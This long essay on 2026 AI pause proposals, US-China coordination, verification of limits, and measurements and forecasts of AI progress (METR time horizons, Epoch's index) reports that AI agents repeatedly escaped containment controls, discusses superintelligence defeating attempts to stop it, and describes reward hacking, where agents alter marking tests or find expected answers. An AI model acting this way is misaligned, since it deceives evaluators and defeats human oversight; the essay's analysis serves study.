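Critics of Grace's view answer that AI is far more profitable than most of her examples and matters more to military power. They add that a careful developer who stops may let a careless one take the lead. Anthropic applies this argument to countries in its paper on the United States and China in 2028. It argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules for it, and that their present lead depends on having more compute.

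Falling costs would make any prohibition harder to maintain. Suppose the cost of training a system of a given ability halves every year. A project that costs $10 billion today, which only a few companies and governments could afford, would cost about $10 million in ten years, and thousands of organisations could afford it. Inspectors who started with a few conspicuous companies would have more organisations to watch every year.

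Grace's answer to the argument from competition is that AI is a poor fit for the idea of an arms race. In an ordinary race one side can pull ahead and win, but Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argues that the winner here may be the AI itself. Suppose a country that builds superintelligence gains a prize W, unless the system escapes control, which happens with probability p and costs the country L. If its rival is holding back, building is worthwhile only when

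(1 − p)W > pL

If L is four times as large as W, building makes sense only if p is below 20 per cent. A government that put p at 30 per cent would hold back as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. If it thought the rival was building anyway, it would face much of the danger whatever it did, and might as well try to win. A government that put p at 5 per cent would build whatever its rival did. So Grace's argument works only if governments believe the danger is large and can tell what their rivals are doing.

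### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly got past the controls meant to contain them, and the two leading AI companies began to hold back parts of their work. In August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI said this pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release. In September it again suspended training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had tightened its security and blocked internet access (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

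Executives also began to ask for limits on the whole industry. On 9 September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported OpenAI's appeal in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later, Siddiqui (2026) wrote in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, but that the rivals might not agree.

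Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published the most detailed proposal the next day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, linked his plan to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability, if developers spent it on alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend), could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He had seen little sense in calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. His plan has three steps:

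- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had also delayed pre-training its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News reports that he also said smaller-scale research was continuing and the company would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January.

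A six-week pause is a real sacrifice for a leading AI company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay passage in which Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The pause could therefore use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. A delay of a year or two would use up all of it, so American companies cannot delay that long by themselves unless their lead grows or China slows down too. The calls for caution had not slowed Anthropic by the autumn. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR judged the company to be improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

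Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If a company produced such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 12 per cent and a 90-day wait by at most 75 per cent. The effect would be smaller in practice, because people and older models would continue the research during the wait.

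### Washington and Beijing

All of these measures were voluntary, as was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Trump promised in the same week never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and his administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves. But it has also been willing to restrict them. In June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

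After Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a continuing dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei (2026) welcomed the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The channel could help each government tell an accident from an attack, but it does not limit what either may build.

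Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem, since a pact between competitors to hold back their products may count as a cartel. UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Amodei's answer is legislation that would have regulators test the most advanced models and block the training or release of any that pose an unacceptable risk.

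In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of self-interest, as Andreessen has accused AI executives. Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Jensen Huang, for example, sees no need for one, and he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips. Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions and expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, so Trump's refusal may not settle American policy for long.

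### The case for an international halt

Some critics want a worldwide halt rather than a slower pace. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that nobody can choose an AI system's goals precisely, because developers train these systems rather than designing them piece by piece. In their view, a superintelligence would probably end up with goals incompatible with human survival and would be able to defeat any attempt to stop it. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence to learn from it. They therefore want governments to monitor large collections of advanced chips everywhere and to shut down any attempt to build superintelligence, by force if necessary.

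The AI Futures Project reaches a similar recommendation from its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. They do not think companies are on course to align such a system, and they fear that a misaligned one would build its own successors. China could probably also steal the method for training it. They say that ideally the whole industry would pause and an international agreement would follow.

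Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, and that a halt would delay cures for diseases that are killing people now. He also believes developers can make AI safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He thinks Anthropic's standards are still badly inadequate and that its competing at the frontier encourages others to race.

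They disagree mostly about whether lessons from today's models will carry over to far more capable ones. Amodei regards current models as a "gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a system able to escape control may behave quite differently from one that cannot, and a year or two of experiments on weaker models would not be enough.

A halt might also make matters worse when it ended. If chip production and research on algorithms continued during it, the first developer to restart could make a sudden leap, with less time to notice problems. Grace lists a related objection, that safety work may be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive, so developers should get close to them and then stop. Both are objections to stopping too early or stopping only the largest training runs. They are weaker against a halt that also limits chips and lets safety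 research continue.

The fear that a rival will get there first is an argument against stopping alone. A joint halt would bind the rival too, provided each side could check that the other was complying.

### What an agreement would have to verify

An agreement needs a limit that outsiders can measure. They can estimate compute from chip sales, electricity use and the size of buildings. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed cap on compute would gradually permit more dangerous systems. Amodei prefers thresholds based on what models can do, although he doesn't specify what they should be. These would follow the danger more closely, but inspectors would need access to the company to test its models.

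OpenAI's plan shows how hard that is. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. The essay proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, which reports these weaknesses, adds that Altman and Brockman do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

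Amodei's embedded evaluators, modelled on the supervisors who work inside banks, could see much more, but they could also disclose what they saw. METR had unusually wide access to Anthropic's data, yet the company kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the public report, partly to avoid showing others how to go faster. The American and Chinese governments would have stronger reasons to keep each other's inspectors out. They would need checks that reveal whether a limit has been broken and little else, such as a shared register of advanced chips or sealed devices that record how heavily the chips are used.

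Inspectors would also have to find undeclared data centres early enough for governments to respond. If a secret project needed six months to produce a dangerous system, and inspectors took four months to notice it and governments took another three to respond, the response would come a month too late.

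## What do measurements of AI progress show?

Whether six months is a long time for a secret AI project depends on how fast AI is improving. Researchers find that speed hard to measure because models keep reaching the highest scores the tests allow. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to computer science. Random guessing earns 25 per cent, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023. But about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93 per cent, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated because it can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones.

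Tests written to be much harder have not lasted long either. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Between the two scores, Epoch AI found errors affecting 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it issued a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. Even if Tier 4 had the same error rate as the full set and every error made a problem impossible to get right, the best model at launch would have solved only about 9 per cent of the sound problems, still far below 97.6 per cent.

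ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a harder successor to an earlier set of puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In May 2025 Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* described the models of the time as almost completely unable to do puzzles that people often solve in a few minutes. Nine months later Google reported a score of 77.1 per cent for its Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which uses a different kind of problem. Scores on different versions are not directly comparable, so a trend covering many years needs a common scale.

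### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's scale is human working time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will manage it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which has four steps:

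1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
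3. It gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the model's success rate against human time, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half for any value of k. If k is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, and a third of the time on tasks twice as long as h.

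A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with this horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

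### From minutes to a working week

In January, METR (2026) re-measured 14 models with an enlarged set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The first five rows below come from those measurements. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee, and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
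|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

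In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, so the January figures in the table are slightly too high for the newer models.

The growth is exponential, but its measured speed depends on the start date. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days. Among models released since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and among those released since 2024, every 89 days. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days by about 17.

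Part of the faster rate comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's older set and 131 days on its new one, for much the same models over the same years. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement, though it thinks the tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

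By 2026, METR had begun to run short of tasks that the models would fail. It warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on this set, since only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks well beyond the model's ability. Without them, the upper end of the confidence interval becomes very high. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, the figure before the correction, to 8 or 20. Lee also explains why METR cannot simply add longer tasks. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs to do it.

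METR nevertheless published an extended set in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These second-hand figures fit the earlier ones. A 12-hour horizon in February, doubling every 3.6 to 4 months, would reach 40 to 46 hours by September, when Astra came out. The agreement is only rough, because the two measurements use different tasks and the February figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

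### Are the human timings good enough?

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticises the graph's vertical axis, which is based on how long tasks take people. He examines the original 2025 version, in which most of the tasks between a minute and several hours long came from a collection called HCAST. METR had 286 successful timings for 97 of these tasks, or about three per task. It recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks rewarded them for being slow.

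Hourly pay gave people less reason to work slowly than it seems, because METR also paid a bonus to whoever finished a task fastest. The bonus was the full hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task. On a task that averages two hours, someone on $75 an hour could earn another $75 by taking an extra hour, but might lose a $150 bonus. The small, unrepresentative sample is a more serious problem. METR says its times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does such work every day.

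How much this matters depends on whether the error is proportionally the same for short and long tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers on whom METR bases its task times. If every task time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. With a doubling every four months, models would reach each horizon about 13 months later than the graph shows. A constant error would therefore greatly change estimates of what models can do now but have fairly little effect on the trend. If METR instead overstates the times for long tasks by a larger factor than for short ones, the horizon has grown more slowly than the graph suggests.

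The January data cannot rule that out. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the other 26 would take. The newest models' scores depend most heavily on these long tasks, so their time horizons are based partly on measurement and partly on judgement about how long a task should take.

Witkin also notes that about 34 per cent of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which may have been in models' training data. Memorised solutions would inflate scores unevenly and make models look more capable than they are. METR keeps some tasks private, and in January it removed or revised tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring, but these steps do not show how much memorisation had inflated earlier scores.

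### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks must have answers that a program can check, because a program marks the results. A single mistake rarely does much harm, and nothing in the task changes while the agent is thinking. METR rated its tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" that make real work harder. Second Thoughts points out that the mean score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while METR put writing a good research paper at between 9 and 15. Witkin reports that no model succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks METR should have made that its main result.

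Those results cover models released up to March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, so the 30 per cent is out of date. In reply to the wider complaint, METR says it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and concedes that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The software graph is therefore decent evidence that AI is improving quickly, but a poor guide to how long a task AI can handle in law or management.

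*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, November 2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article that describes two tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did this less well than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. A test that every model fails shows a current limit, but it can't be used to measure the rate of progress until some model begins to pass.

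METR has also tried a measure that doesn't simply mark a task as pass or fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve equal improvements. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1 per cent gain in speed, much of it on ideas that fail. Six models each had up to $10,000 to spend. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. These results come from only one contest and rely on very uncertain estimates of human costs, but the method counts partial progress and includes the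 cost of running the AI.

### Is 50 per cent too low a bar?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, objects to measuring progress at a 50 per cent success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the excitement over Mythos Preview, he pointed out that a system which fails half the time is not reliable, and that nobody has data for success rates of 95 or 99 per cent. An agent that succeeds half the time is usable by a programmer who checks every result, but not by a bank that sends the output straight to customers.

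METR answers that the 80% horizon has grown at much the same rate as the 50% one, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. But the 80% horizon is much shorter. Naam puts Mythos Preview's at about 4 hours, against at least 16 hours for 50% success. A ratio of four corresponds to k = 1 in the formula above. If the curve kept that shape at higher success rates, the model's horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%.

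These last figures only illustrate the size of the gap, because METR cannot measure that end of the curve. Doing so would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Faulty tasks would also distort the results more. If one task in fifty were impossible, a flawless agent would score 98 per cent and appear unable to reach 99. Marcus is therefore right that the graph provides little evidence about dependable performance. But the growth can still be real, because a model can share its predecessor's weakness at 99 per cent and still be far more capable.

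### When models cheat

Some agents get a high score without doing the work, for example by changing the test that marks their code or finding the expected answer in a file. This is called reward hacking, because the agent earns the reward in a way its developers did not intend. Counting such a run as a success overstates the model's time horizon, while counting it as a failure may understate it if the model could have done the task properly.

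METR searches the runs with language models and keywords, looks through them by hand, and has several people review those it flags. The task's instructions can make a flagged run hard to judge. Metavert mentions cases from January 2026 in which evaluators penalised agents for aiming at a score threshold that the task had told them to reach. Because there are so few long tasks, a few of these judgements can noticeably change a leading model's result.

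### One index from many tests

Epoch AI takes a different route to a long trend. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, including ones that have since become saturated. The statistical idea comes from school testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets one capability number, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which reflects how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

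score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the known scores at once. No model has to take every test. If some models took both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, so models that never took the same test can still be compared.

Suppose a is 0.2 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 130 and 150. A model at 150 should score 98 per cent on the first and 50 per cent on the second. A model at 160 should score nearly 100 per cent on the first and 88 per cent on the second, so the harder benchmark separates the two models much more clearly. Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Zero therefore has no special meaning, and a model at 150 is not "15 per cent better" than one at 130.

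On this scale GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 142 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The pace has changed little since then. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, compares Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024 with OpenAI's figure of 16.4 since August 2025, which is based on the company's internal version of the index. Marcus also noted that Mythos Preview, which looked startling on METR's graph, was not far off trend on the ECI.

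The speed-up in 2024 may be narrower than a general index suggests. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. WeirdML V2, a test that allows no outside tools, showed no similar change, but its record from before reasoning models appeared is short, so a change would be hard to detect.

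### Why a straight line can mislead

The ECI line has been roughly straight since 2024, while METR's horizon curves steeply upwards unless plotted on a logarithmic scale. The two trends are compatible because a steady rise in ECI corresponds to repeated doublings of the horizon. By Naam's rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, that makes three doublings, or one every four months.

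Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can settle which impression is right. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has a unit of AI capability with that property. Every scale measures something related to capability, and equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in capability. People can say with some confidence that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5, but whether the gap between them is bigger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-4 depends on the scale used.

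Gains in score also may not match gains in usefulness. In the example above, five extra points would raise a model's score from 50 to 73 per cent on the harder benchmark and from 98 to 99 per cent on the easier one. The smaller gain might still be worth more to a business if it can stop checking every result at 99 per cent. A large gain could be worth nothing if the system still falls short of what the task requires. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

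### What goes into the models

Part of the improvement comes from using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Developers also learned to get more from each calculation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is equivalent to nearly a threefold increase in compute each year. Together, the two trends imply a roughly thirteenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", the amount a developer would have needed to get the same performance with the old methods.

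The ability gained from more effective compute varies, and depends partly on where developers use it. In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity, the measure of next-word prediction it had proposed for setting limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that it barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. While perplexity was nearly flat, METR's horizon grew from under four minutes to about six hours. thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the perplexity curve is partly an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of unseen text.

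## How do forecasters arrive at dates, and why do the dates differ?

To get a date from a measured trend, a forecaster must decide which point on the scale counts as the milestone and how fast AI will move towards it. In 2020 nobody had a scale like METR's, so the most influential forecast of the time began with the human brain.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to a brain, and when somebody would be able to afford it. Her lowest estimate, or "anchor", was the amount of computation a person's brain does in thirty years of learning. A common estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second, and thirty years is roughly 10^9 seconds, which gives about 10^24 calculations.

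Her highest estimate, about 10^41, covered the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary past, in case researchers have to repeat evolution's whole search. The estimates between the two were for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and they depend heavily on how long the network must work at a task before it gets feedback. She gave each anchor a weight, then projected trends in chip prices, algorithms and budgets to estimate when developers could afford the computation.

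Cotra's median was about 2050, with a good deal of probability in the 2030s and 2040s, according to Sarma and colleagues. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Other analysts have since put newer trends into similar models and got central dates around 2030.

The dates moved so far because they depend on how fast effective compute grows as well as on the estimate for the brain. If the price of a calculation and the number of calculations needed both halve every two and a half years, a fixed budget buys ten times as much effective compute after about four years. An error of a factor of ten in the brain estimate therefore shifts the date by about four years, and the 17 factors of ten between the lowest and highest anchors span about seventy years. If effective compute instead grows thirteenfold a year, as recent trends imply, the same range takes only 15 years.

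Sarma and colleagues object that the method assumes, without showing it, that a system with as much compute as a brain will be as capable as one. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, twenty times the lowest anchor, which is the figure for a human lifetime, yet GPT-4 could not do most human work. The anchors are most useful for showing that the compute required may be within reach this century, and much less useful for choosing between 2030 and 2050.

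### Extending a trend to a month of work

Forecasters can extrapolate from METR's time horizon measurements without reference to the brain. This method assumes that the trend will continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

Take a month of skilled work, or 167 hours, as the target. In March 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The number of doublings still to go is

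log2(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

At four months per doubling, models reach the target after 13.5 months, in about May 2027. At seven months per doubling, the rate METR first reported in 2025, they take almost two years. The table shows the same calculation for the same model's 80% horizon of about 4 hours and for a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Target | Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
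|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 50% | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| A working month | 80% | around New Year 2028 | May 2029 |
| A working year | 50% | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| A working year | 80% | March 2029 | June 2031 |

The slower trend delays the first date by ten months. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 delays it by eight months, and requiring a year's work instead of a month's delays it by fourteen. Two people who agree about the trend can therefore still be almost two years apart. The starting figure matters less. If the 80 per cent horizon was 3.1 hours instead of 4, the date for a working month moves by about six weeks on the faster trend.

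The later, second-hand report that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could handle tasks about a working week long hardly changes the first date. Starting from 40 hours, two more doublings at four months each again lead to May 2027. The slower trend now gives an earlier date, late 2027, because the horizon grew faster than that trend over the summer.

All these dates are for tasks like METR's. Naam argues from OpenAI and Google's internal data that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in real work than in tests like METR's. He writes that the length of task AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. This is only four months of data from one company, but it covers the work that an AI-centred world would require. If he is right, models could complete month-long tasks like METR's long before they could do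 a month's work for any employer.

### The AI Futures Model

A straight extrapolation also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project combined extrapolation with this speed-up in a model whose milestones run from the Automated Coder, through the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), to superintelligence. TED-AI would be better than the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

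The model tracks effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments, a skill the modellers call research taste. Better research then makes effective compute grow faster. To get a date from this loop, the modellers must estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They first based this estimate on METR's time horizons, but they weren't sure what horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

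*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published in August, therefore adds two other ways of setting the level. The one its authors prefer is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it grows exponentially:

uplift after t months = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u is the uplift today and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, set u at 2 and d at 5, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this simple version gives about May 2028.

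The weak point in Kokotajlo's forecast is its figure for today's uplift from AI. A study by METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 (the geometric mean), but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If Kokotajlo's other numbers stay the same, a true uplift of 1.04 in August would put the Automated Coder in spring 2030, while an uplift of 4 would put it in September 2027.

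The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the modellers extend that trend to the revenue they would expect when an Automated Coder first exists. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and how much compute a company reserves for customers.

Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and took this as some reason for confidence. But he chose the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. He and his co-authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have leaned towards their existing views. They also adjust the model's output by hand. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought its 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was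 overconfident and lowered it to 60 per cent.

### The forecast of November 2026

In November METR attributed most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. They had not expected so large a speed-up by that month. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, its probability had been less than 4 per cent.

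They responded with several quick forecasts of when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
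| Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

If nobody deliberately and substantially slows the work, all of the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027, and their individual estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030.

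Most of the table's five rows rely on what one company measured or reported about itself, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. The first row is also based on the assumption that METR's estimate is correct. The model gave that estimate less than a 4 per cent chance, so either the model or the estimate may be wrong, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR admits readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, because much of the evidence is missing from the public version. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, makes the model's forecasts later, because most of the runs that reach 1.7 by November were growing faster than that.

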